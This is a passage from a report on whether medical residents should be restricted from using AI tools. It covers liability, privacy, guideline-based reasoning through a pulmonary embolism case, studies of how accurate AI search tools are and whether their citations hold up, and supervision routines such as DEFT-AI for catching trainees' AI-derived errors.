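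Supervisors can get better evidence by watching trainees work. The Missouri group recommends supervised practical stations and in-person examinations without AI, and DFCM forbids AI in all formal examinations. A programme could test trainees this way and still allow AI on the ward. But an examination lasts only a few hours, and a resident who can reason without AI when required may not do so in routine work. Wachter suggests that AI could, with the patient's permission, review recorded interviews and give the student feedback that busy attendings don't have time to give.

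### Legal responsibility

Doctors cannot pass responsibility for a decision to the software. DFCM reports that the Canadian Medical Protective Association considers doctors fully accountable for clinical decisions and for checking AI-generated content before it enters the record. Ontario's medical regulator forbids doctors to delegate medical judgement and requires their notes to reflect their own assessment.

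The physicians Parsons and Rodman make a broader ethical argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they think a person must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. The American Medical Association similarly insists in its new framework that doctors remain central to patient care, according to Owens' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

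None of this requires doctors to reach every decision unaided. They are also responsible when they consult a textbook or phone a colleague, and Queen's University lets residents use AI under the same regulator. To take responsibility for a recommendation, though, a doctor must understand it well enough to defend it, which an early trainee may be unable to do. In that case, the legal argument for restricting AI depends on the educational one.

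The law is also unsettled. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and Sánchez says using AI is not yet customary. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. If consulting AI becomes standard practice, a rule against it could increase a hospital's legal risk.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 *BMJ* opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. These are allegations, and Sánchez does not say whether any concern trainees. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a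 recommendation, and to have a better reason for accepting one than that the system produced it.

American and European regulators both recognise automation bias, but their rules apply mainly to companies. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration is concerned about urgent decisions because clinicians may have no time for such a review. Its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the law but is not binding.

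Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act is in force, but this requirement does not yet apply. According to Sánchez, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include most AI medical devices, until 2 August 2028. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

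Even then, as Sánchez points out, a doctor can satisfy a requirement for human oversight by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. A resident may also use a general-purpose chatbot that its developer never offered as a medical device, and neither set of rules is designed mainly for that situation.

### Patient data

A resident who pastes a case into a public chatbot may disclose confidential information to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. Removing the patient's name may not be enough, because an age, a rare diagnosis and a genetic result can together identify someone. In *Health Professional Students’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, 87% of 388 students agreed that using generative AI risked breaching confidentiality.

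Privacy is a strong reason to forbid public chatbots for patient care, but not to forbid every tool. Tran and colleagues describe sandboxing, running the AI in a controlled environment that prevents it from sending data outside. DFCM already requires residents to use approved tools for patient-related tasks and to get the patient's explicit consent. Its ban on AI-generated differential diagnoses also applies to approved tools, so it goes further than privacy requires.

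An approved tool protects privacy only if residents use it. If it is slow or requires three logins, a tired resident may go back to the chatbot on their phone. Hospitals that want to protect privacy therefore have a reason to provide a good secure tool as well as to prohibit insecure ones.

### How better tools would change the argument

Some of these reasons would be weaker if models were more accurate, and others if they were more secure. The table covers two hypothetical cases, a model that is almost always right and a secure, hospital-approved tool that is no more accurate than today's.

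| Reason for restriction | Almost perfect model | Secure, approved tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees must learn to reason unaided | Weaker, but still applies | Still applies |
| Trainees can't spot a wrong answer | Much weaker | Still applies |
| Models invent facts | Almost disappears | Still applies |
| Supervisors can't tell what a trainee knows | Still applies | Still applies |
| The doctor is legally responsible | Still applies unless the law changes | Still applies |
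| Patient data may leak | Still applies | Mostly disappears |

Even a very accurate model would make errors that matter. If a doctor consulted it for 20 patients a day and it was right 99% of the time, it would be wrong about once every five working days. By then the doctor might have stopped looking for errors. But patients would probably still be better off than if the doctor or resident worked alone.

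Unaided reasoning would keep some of its value because a model can only work with the findings it receives. A resident who has never learned about myasthenia gravis may not ask whether a patient's weakness gets worse through the day, and without that detail even an excellent model may suggest the wrong disease. A system that interviewed patients itself would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to examine the patients.

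Teaching doctors to overrule AI could eventually become counterproductive. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describes an August 2026 *JAMA* essay which concludes that AI working alone will quite possibly provide better care than doctors who use it, at least in some areas. If so, doctors who intervened in those areas would on average make the diagnosis worse. Residents would then need more practice in explaining options and weighing a patient's wishes, and less in competing with the model.

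### The case against a ban

A resident who never uses AI during training may be unprepared for a practice where everyone else does. Most American physicians already use it professionally. In *The Listening Machine*, Baggett (2026), who directs AI for an emergency department in Minnesota, assumes that learners will use AI and thinks teachers should help them use it while they develop independent reasoning. At the meeting Tanner reported on, Theo Zanos, who heads a health AI division at Northwell Health in New York, said that doctors who use AI will replace those who don't.

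A graduate could probably learn to operate a chatbot within weeks, but learning when to disbelieve one is harder. The Lahore physicians made serious mistakes despite their training. A total ban would leave residents to learn this skill after graduation, whereas a programme that restricted AI only for real patients could let them practise on invented cases. But a doctor who finishes residency unable to diagnose unaided would have much more to learn, which is a good reason for caution early in training if educators are unsure which risk is greater.

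Bans may also lead residents to hide their AI use. Almost all the residents surveyed at Griffin Hospital used AI in clinical work, and a ban would not make the tools less useful to them. A resident who consults a chatbot secretly can't ask the attending whether its answer makes sense. No study appears to have measured whether bans increase hidden use.

Some trainees might welcome a limit. In *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, 91% of students agreed that AI could create dependency and 85% that it could cause a long-term loss of clinical skills. One student told Wachter they planned to become an "AI vegan". But people often keep using things they worry about, and Wachter thinks programmes can't rely on students' caution alone.

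The most serious objection is that a ban may deny a patient a better diagnosis. Missing a diagnosis that AI would have caught harms the patient as much as a missed diagnosis caused by AI. Wachter told AAMC that the health system already provides poor care and that rejecting AI as too frightening is "not a neutral decision". Several trials partly support him, since doctors using a model did better on written cases than doctors using their usual references.

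Patients may lose less from Toronto's ban than this suggests, because it applies only to residents. A supervising doctor can still ask an AI about the case after the resident has reasoned through it, which gives the patient the second opinion without taking away the resident's practice. This works only if the supervisor is available, has time and hears the important facts.

Tran and colleagues point out that GP trainees in rural practices often work with little immediate supervision, and suggest that AI could partly make up for this. A ban would deny these trainees help when they have few alternatives, but there might also be nobody nearby to notice if the AI were wrong.

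## Using peer-reviewed guidelines in place of generated answers

A resident who is not allowed to ask a chatbot for a diagnosis or treatment plan still has to look things up. The main alternative is a clinical practice guideline. Guidelines can replace a chatbot for some questions but give little help with others.

### How experts make a guideline

A guideline committee begins with specific questions, such as whether a blood test can safely rule out a clot in the lungs without a scan. It searches several databases for studies and publishes the dates and scope of the search, which makes it harder to pick only the studies it prefers. It then judges how far to trust the combined results and decides what to recommend.

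Many committees use the GRADE method for those two judgements. They rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. A committee lowers the rating if the studies had serious flaws, conflicting results or too few participants, or if their patients differed from those the guideline covers. It also lowers the rating if researchers seem to have left disappointing results unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence if, for example, the effect is very large.

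The committee then rates each recommendation as strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means almost all well-informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means many would not. Strength also depends on harms, costs and what patients value. Good evidence can lead to a conditional recommendation if the benefit is small and the side effects are unpleasant.

The *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar system with different labels. Pulmonary embolism is a blockage of an artery in the lungs, usually by a blood clot. The American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and eight other professional societies produced the guideline. Each recommendation has a class for its strength and a level for the quality of its evidence. Class 1 is the strongest, 2a and 2b are weaker,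 and class 3 means a test or treatment is useless or harmful. Level A is the best evidence, and level C is limited data or expert opinion.

Committee members had to disclose their ties to industry and could not vote on sections that those ties might affect. The two main sponsors accept no commercial support for their guidelines, and members volunteer their time. A separate committee reviewed the draft, and the guideline lists the reviewers' industry ties too. These rules reduce companies' influence but can't remove it, because a member who was barred from voting may still have persuaded colleagues who voted.

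The process is slow. The main search for evidence ran from February to October 2024, the committee added selected studies until April 2025, and the guideline came out in February 2026. A resident who opens it in December 2026 will find no studies from roughly the past 20 months.

### What a trainee gains

A guideline's text stays the same until its publishers revise it, so a resident and an attending who disagree can open the same page. They can check who wrote it, which studies support a recommendation and how certain the committee was. A chatbot may give a different answer each time, and it can state a guess as firmly as an established fact. Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell which version produced an answer. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) could identify the tested version of OpenEvidence only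 by its date, because it had no version number.

A guideline also leaves much of the reasoning to the trainee. This makes it slower to use than a chatbot, but the trainee gets more practice.

### A patient with a possible pulmonary embolism

Suppose a 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department with breathlessness and a sharp chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He had a knee operation three weeks ago, and his heart rate is 104 beats per minute. His legs look normal and he is not coughing up blood. He has never had a clot, does not have cancer and takes no anticoagulant.

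Thinking of pulmonary embolism is the most important step, and the resident has to do it without the guideline. The man could also have pneumonia, a heart attack or a strained muscle, and a resident who immediately settles on pneumonia won't open a guideline on clots. The resident also has to ask about the operation and examine the legs, because the guideline's scores are only as accurate as the findings entered.

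Scanning everyone with these symptoms would be wasteful, since fewer than 10% of patients evaluated for pulmonary embolism have it. The guideline therefore offers several ways to estimate the probability first. One is the Wells score, which gives this man 1.5 points for a heart rate above 100 and 1.5 for surgery in the past four weeks. He gets no points for signs of a clot in the leg, a previous clot, coughing up blood or cancer. For the remaining item, the resident has to decide whether pulmonary embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis, which would add three points.

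Many patients next have a D-dimer test, which measures fragments that the body releases when it breaks down clots. If the probability of an embolism is below 50%, the guideline allows doctors to rule it out when the result, in micrograms per litre, is below ten times the patient's age. This man's threshold is 680, and his result is 600.

The guideline also includes an alternative called YEARS. The clinician checks whether the patient has signs of a clot in the leg, is coughing up blood, or has pulmonary embolism as the most likely diagnosis. The D-dimer threshold is 1,000 if none of the three applies and 500 if any does.

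| | Resident thinks pneumonia is more likely | Resident thinks an embolism is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Wells score | 3 | 6 |
| Wells, two groups | Embolism unlikely (4 or less) | Embolism likely (more than 4) |
| Wells, three groups | Moderate probability (2 to 6) | Moderate probability (2 to 6) |
| YEARS threshold | 1,000 | 500 |
| What to do with a D-dimer of 600 | No scan | Scan, by YEARS or the two-group Wells score |

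The resident's opinion about the most likely diagnosis therefore determines whether the man has a scan. If he scores six, the two versions of the Wells score also support different decisions. A resident who used the three-group version could call his probability moderate, apply the threshold of 680 and rule out the diagnosis they thought most likely, although a scan would be safer.

Creager and colleagues give the evidence for adjusting the threshold by age. In a study of 3,346 patients, doctors did not scan people over 50 whose results fell between the standard threshold of 500 and their higher, age-adjusted threshold. Only 0.3% of these people had a clot within three months, well below the 2% that experts generally accept. The committee rated the recommendation class 2a, with moderate evidence from randomised trials. It was therefore less sure of this than of the need for a targeted history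 and thorough examination, which it rated class 1 with level A evidence.

If the man needs a scan, the guideline recommends a CT scan with dye in the lung arteries, or a scan comparing air and blood flow in the lungs if he can't have the CT. It advises against using a heart ultrasound to confirm or rule out an embolism. If he has an embolism, five severity categories help the resident decide whether he can go home. For most patients, the guideline recommends newer anticoagulant tablets over drugs such as warfarin. The resident still has to find out whether the man has a bleeding risk that makes those tablets dangerous.

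### Where guidelines fall short

Most guidelines start from a disease rather than from the complaint a patient arrives with. There are exceptions, such as an American guideline on chest pain, but few would help much with a patient who has felt tired and breathless for a month. A chatbot will suggest diagnoses for any description of symptoms. A programme that bans chatbots and offers guidelines instead gives residents little help with working out possible diagnoses, so they have to rely on a textbook, a colleague or their own knowledge.

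Guidelines also work poorly for patients with several diseases. Most studies of D-dimer thresholds excluded people who were taking anticoagulants, so the age-adjusted threshold would not apply to this man if he already took one for atrial fibrillation. Guidelines for different diseases can give conflicting advice for the same person. For example, an anti-inflammatory drug that helps arthritis can damage kidneys that are already failing.

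Experts sometimes disagree even about one disease. American guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or more, while the European Society of Cardiology uses 140/90. Two rules in the same guideline can also conflict. If this man's D-dimer were 800 and he met none of the YEARS criteria, he would not need a scan under YEARS but would need one under the age-adjusted threshold.

A trainee can follow a guideline as uncritically as a chatbot's answer. The recommendation on age-adjusted D-dimer gives the formula without a minimum age. Applied literally, the formula sets a threshold of 300 for a 30-year-old, lower than the standard 500, which could lead to an unnecessary scan. The study tested the adjustment in people over 50, but this appears only in the explanation further down. The formula also works only for laboratories that report D-dimer in fibrinogen equivalent units. Another common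 unit gives numbers about half as large, so a resident who overlooked the unit could wrongly rule out a clot.

### How AI search tools produce an answer

OpenEvidence, which Toronto's family medicine residents may use for private study, and UpToDate Expert AI try to combine a chatbot's range with published sources. The tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes in its most common form. It works roughly as follows:

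1. The developer divides papers and guidelines into short passages.
2. Software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. When a doctor asks a question, the software turns it into numbers in the same way and finds the passages that match it most closely.
4. The software gives the question and those passages to a language model.
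5. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

This process allows the sources to be updated without retraining the model, and it gives the doctor sources to check the answer against. But the search may miss the right passage or return an outdated one. The model may also misinterpret a passage or fill a gap with information from its training. It still generates text one token at a time, so a sentence is not guaranteed to agree with its source.

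These tools are also funded differently from guidelines. OpenEvidence is free to use and relies on advertising and venture capital, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. A resident can look up who abstained from a vote on a guideline, but can't do the same for an OpenEvidence answer. This does not show that advertisers influence the answers.

### How accurate the tools are

Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether specialised tools are better than general chatbots. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study by researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Part of the study used public test questions that may have been in the general models' training data. The more convincing part used 100 questions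 based on physicians' real queries, and three physicians rated each answer without knowing which tool had produced it. The companies behind both specialised tools criticised the study, and OpenEvidence accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The researchers stand by their results and disclosures.

Feng and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, again without knowing which tool wrote them. The physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate about 25 percentage points more often than they rated it less accurate. But OpenEvidence supplied the 620 main questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. The physicians took a median of about two minutes to submit a rating, so they can't have checked many facts. In the main analysis,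 they did not see the citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead was for the quality of its sources. It also led among physicians who did see the citations.

According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU study's questions came from users of a version of ChatGPT for organisations, while their own came from OpenEvidence users. Each study therefore favoured the kind of tool its questions came from. Neither study compared the tools with a doctor reading a guideline or measured patient outcomes.

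Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested how well models recall and apply guidelines. Ten models, including OpenEvidence, answered 1,536 questions in Chinese. All ten got at least 97% of the guideline facts right. They scored between 29% and 66% of the available points when a question described a patient and stated the problem, and between 18% and 45% when they had to recognise the problem from a laboratory report. OpenEvidence did best on the laboratory reports.

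The models lost many points for not stating the relevant rule and naming a source for it. They rarely made the serious errors that the researchers had listed in advance, so the low scores do not show that most of the advice was dangerous. The models performed worst when nobody identified the problem for them, which is also when a guideline helps least. A resident who needs help recognising a disease cannot assume that a tool will provide it just because the tool has information from the guideline.

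*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, likewise found that OpenEvidence did best on structured questions covered by guidelines and was less consistent on complex cases. It often reinforced what clinicians had already decided. The user's location may also matter. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of OpenEvidence's answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but searches from the United States matched management guidelines better. A resident in Toronto should therefore check whether an answer follows Canadian practice. OpenEvidence released new models in September 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*), so most of these results describe older versions.

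### Whether citations support the answers

Tools that search the literature seem to have largely solved the problem of invented papers. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the tool's answers.

A generated citation can point to a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a PubMed number, which identifies a paper in a medical database, for every clinical claim. It gave 577 different numbers, about 79% of which belonged to papers from unrelated fields. A resident who checked only that a paper existed would have been falsely reassured. The model was citing from memory, which is harder than citing a passage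 it has just received.

A model that searches the web can still make claims that its cited sources don't support. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer systems make similar mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives an example from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

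In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. GPT-5 mini did best, with quotations that fully supported 78% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them.

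Most of the remaining claims had partial support. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug and the dose but not the week. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%. Claude Opus 5 had not invented most of these details, but it had made them harder to check. Results may be worse for real questions, because the researchers generated theirs from the guidelines.

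Guidelines contain citation errors too. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compare claims with the titles and abstracts of the papers they cite. They applied it to about 57,000 citations in guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the claim they were meant to support. Reviewers confirmed 32 of the 100 flagged cases they checked, which suggests an error rate of at least 1% to 2%. More than half of the confirmed errors concerned whether a treatment works.

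Many of GPT-5's citations did not match any paper. Among citations to real papers, guidelines did hardly better than GPT-5 by a stricter measure. The same software found full or partial support for 54% of guideline citations and for roughly half of the real papers that GPT-5 cited from memory in ordinary reference styles. Both figures are probably too low, because an abstract leaves out much of what a paper contains.

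### Checking a generated recommendation

Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they checked the model's answers by gut feeling, by rereading them, by asking it more questions or by looking at its references. Gut feeling works only for someone who knows the subject. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about the October 2026 study of OpenEvidence's users, reports that 35% to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, were outside the doctor's own field.

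*When fluency outpaces provenance* proposes checking whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation and what they intend to do. Suppose the resident gets an answer from an AI tool stating that "a D-dimer below ten times the patient's age rules out pulmonary embolism", with a citation to the guideline by Creager and colleagues. The guideline exists and covers pulmonary embolism, so the statement passes the first check.

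To make the second check, the resident has to find the recommendation and compare it with the tool's sentence word by word. The tool's sentence omits that the rule applies only to patients with a low or intermediate probability of an embolism. Zhang and colleagues call this error scope inflation, because it extends a recommendation to people it does not cover. They also describe strength inflation, such as turning "should" into "must", and causal upgrade, which presents an association as a cause. The most common fault in their study was an added detail that the quotation did not support, like the week for starting aspirin. Doses, dates and patient groups therefore deserve particular attention.

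The third check is whether the rule applies to the patient. The man in the emergency department is over 50 and takes no anticoagulant, so the rule could apply to him if the laboratory uses the right unit. But the resident must still judge how likely an embolism is, a step the tool's sentence left out.

Checking one sentence of a generated answer could take several minutes, and an answer may contain dozens. In the study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5's answers contained between 19 and 36 claims on average, depending on the citation style, compared with about 10 in answers by human experts. A busy resident can't check them all, so it makes sense to start with any claim that would change a drug, a dose or the decision to do a test. If a guideline already covers the question, opening it first may be quicker. When the resident doesn't know which guideline or paper to open, an AI search tool can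 help find it, even if the resident ignores the tool's summary.

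## Supervising AI use so that errors are caught

Checking a generated claim takes time, and an attending who hears only the resident's conclusion can't tell whether the resident checked anything. A programme that lets trainees use AI for diagnosis or treatment can make their checking visible by having them work in a fixed order:

1. Before opening the tool, the trainee examines the patient and writes down a differential and a plan.
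2. The trainee gives the tool the patient's findings, without identifying details unless the hospital has approved the tool for them, and leaves out their own differential.
3. The trainee explains each change they want to make to the diagnosis or plan, and names the finding that justifies it.
4. The trainee checks each important change in a guideline, paper or drug reference, not in the tool's summary of it.
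5. The trainee tells the supervisor what they first thought and which parts came from AI.

Turner and Boeckx's (2026) slides for British GP trainers, *AI literate GP training*, give a shorter version: think first, use AI second, verify third. Boeckx leads a company that makes training software, but the advice doesn't depend on any product.

### The DEFT-AI routine

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed DEFT-AI, a set of prompts for supervisors to use in conversation with trainees, in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025). They want supervisors to teach critical thinking explicitly, because users can see little of how a language model reaches an answer. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a model's wrong answers to clinical cases.

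The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Ethical Psychology's *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), a blog summary of the article, describes the steps:

- **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks for the trainee's own reasoning, then asks what they typed into the AI and whether its answer changed their mind.
- **Evidence.** The trainee defends the diagnosis with evidence, and says how the AI might have reached its answer and where it tends to go wrong.
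- **Feedback.** The trainee reflects on gaps in their knowledge and on how they used the tool.
- **Teaching.** The supervisor fills those gaps, whether they concern medicine or AI.
- **AI recommendation.** The supervisor says how the trainee should use AI from then on.

In the last step, the supervisor can set limits for one learner and one kind of case. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, suggest deciding whether the learner should keep using AI in similar cases and whether the supervisor needs to oversee that use directly. A resident might be allowed to use an AI tool for chest infections but have to call the attending before using it for a suspected stroke.

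Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two styles of working with AI. A "centaur" clinician gives the AI a defined task, such as summarising notes, but makes the diagnosis and plans treatment without it. A "cyborg" works back and forth with the AI at every stage. According to Ethical Psychology, they prefer the centaur style for high-risk work because the cyborg style carries a greater risk of deskilling.

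A University of British Columbia guide turns DEFT-AI into questions for students to ask themselves. Students start with their own differential diagnosis, then ask what supports or refutes it and whether the AI's output is evidence-based. Under "feedback", they ask whether they could defend the answer aloud to their supervisor, and under "teaching", whether AI improved their reasoning or replaced it. The guide recommends "Centaur Mode" for high-risk tasks and allows "Cyborg Mode" only for low-risk ones such as drafting emails.

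This version needs no extra staff time, but it is much less useful than the original. A student who doesn't know enough to spot the AI's mistake may sincerely answer every question well and still miss it. This version also omits the final recommendation, so nobody decides whether the student should use AI differently next time.

Supervisors may worry that they know less about AI than their trainees, but Turner and Boeckx say they can rely on skills they already have, such as noticing when reasoning "feels borrowed rather than owned". Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a slide set for hospital doctors who teach, reduces supervision to three questions: what the trainee asked the AI, how they verified the answer, and how it changed their thinking. Ochsner allows three minutes for these at every case presentation. That adds 36 minutes to a round of 12 patients, so many supervisors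 would probably save the questions for cases where AI changed a test, a drug or the main diagnosis.

DEFT-AI is a proposal based on educational theory, so its popularity is not evidence that it prevents errors. If the supervisor first asks about the trainee's reasoning after the trainee has seen the AI's answer, the trainee may misremember it, as did the pilots who later explained their decisions by citing warning signals that had never appeared. A differential that the trainee wrote down before seeing the AI's answer is much better evidence of what they thought.

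### A wrong suggestion caught

In an invented example, a resident is assessing a 68-year-old man with breathlessness, a recent knee operation and a D-dimer of 600. The resident writes "pulmonary embolism most likely, then pneumonia; CT scan" before opening an AI tool. According to the tool's answer, a D-dimer below ten times the patient's age rules out an embolism, so the resident decides to cancel the scan.

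The attending asks what the resident thought before using the tool. "That he had a clot," the resident says. "I was going to scan him." The attending asks what changed. "The tool gave his cut-off as 680, so 600 rules it out. It cited the guideline." "Did you open the guideline?" "No, I just read the summary." They open it and find that the rule applies only when the probability of an embolism is below 50%. "Where would you put him?" the attending asks. "Higher than that. If a clot is the most likely diagnosis, his Wells score is six." "Then does the rule cover him?" "No," the resident says. "He needs the scan." The attending tells the resident to keep using the tool to find guidelines, but to read the recommendation itself before cancelling a test.

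Without the written first answer, the attending would have heard that the D-dimer was below the age-adjusted threshold and that no scan was necessary, which sounds competent. The attending didn't need to remember the rule, only to ask whether the resident had read it. The conversation would not have helped if the resident had not thought of an embolism and the tool had not mentioned one. To catch that kind of error, the attending has to think about the patient independently.

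### Does committing first help?

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing radiologists the AI's assessment along with the image and showing it only after they had recorded their own answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised an answer after seeing that the AI disagreed.

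So committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance partly by making people stick to that answer. This was also a drawback, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in earlier research: people who judge first rely less on wrong advice, but experts who do so are less likely to use advice that is better than their own judgement.

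Committing to an answer first took the radiologists no extra time, but those who did so were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. That would be a bad habit for a trainee, so a programme could ask trainees to call their supervisor whenever they can't resolve a disagreement with the tool.

In the American trial by Everett and colleagues, 39 residents and 31 attendings used a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out their own answers. Physicians who used the AI first scored 85% and those who used it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

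The trial had no seeded errors, so it doesn't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, so whatever made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The result is a fair estimate of how much committing first may lower scores when the advice is mostly right.

Doctors may fail to notice that a tool is getting worse whether they see its advice before or after making their own judgement. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with an AI whose reliability declined. Half saw its advice first, and half judged first. Only three people in each group reported noticing the decline. When asked directly whether the system had changed, ten of those who saw the advice first and eight of the others said it had become less reliable. Those who judged first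 also grew less confident in their initial answers, although these were no less accurate than before.

The case for committing first therefore rests more on learning than on catching errors. Committing first makes the trainee practise recalling diagnoses and gives the supervisor something to compare with the final answer. It may also reassure patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a consultation disliked a doctor's use of diagnostic AI, but not if the doctor had made an independent assessment first.

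### Keeping the model's opinion separate

If a trainee writes a differential first and then pastes it into the chatbot, the chatbot may repeat it, which would look like confirmation. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of cases where the physician had gone first, the AI's list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first and the physicians had worked independently.

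Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's differential that left out the correct diagnosis. The misleading differential made the models on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o's rate fell by about 30 points, while the Gemini 3 Pro versions hardly changed.

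A differential that included the right answer raised the average by 20 points, but part of that gain came from the model repeating the differential. A resident can't tell whether the model's agreement is useful or just repeats their list, so it's safer to give the model only the findings at first. If the resident wants comments on their own list, they can ask afterwards and say they are unsure of it. Lopez and colleagues found that telling three newer models about the clinician's uncertainty recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists.

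### Explaining changes and saying where they came from

Supervisors should ask about the diagnosis and the plan separately, because an attending who hears a correct diagnosis could easily assume that the resident also worked out the plan independently. In a study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents in Ankara sometimes categorised a breast finding correctly but still followed a wrong AI estimate when choosing the management. They paired a wrong category with the right management in only 4% of evaluations.

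Asking whether AI influenced the trainee is useful, but the student ratings collected by Hayden and colleagues didn't distinguish good influence from bad. The supervisor also needs to know which finding justified the change and where the trainee verified it. A citation in the tool's answer is not enough verification, because the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues were much worse at resisting wrong advice when a cited passage seemed to support it.

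OHSU's example disclosure, "the differential I am presenting was generated by AI", warns the attending to be careful but doesn't show which diagnoses to check. It would be more useful for the resident to say "I thought of pneumonia and heart failure, and the tool added an embolism", because this shows what the resident missed and which suggestion needs checking.

OHSU's policy is slightly ambiguous about its own approved tools. One clause exempts tools that OHSU has approved or embedded in its systems from the duty to attribute AI output, but another requires users to disclose any use of AI in clinical work. A programme copying the policy should choose the broader disclosure rule, since approved tools can also be wrong.

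Turner and Boeckx advise trainers to assume that trainees already use AI and to ask about it openly. British registrars don't have to declare their AI use, so a trainer who never asks may never hear about it. If a supervisor lectures a resident for admitting to using AI, the resident will probably not mention it next time.

### Accuracy cues and traffic lights

Software can also prompt a doctor to look more carefully. The earlier Lahore trial showed that wrong advice could mislead even physicians with AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce this problem. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

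Half the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a score and a coloured light for each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Under the trial's registered plan, three models from different companies rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the software averages their ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only if it is 100%. The three models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also generates the recommendations, so its ratings are not independent.

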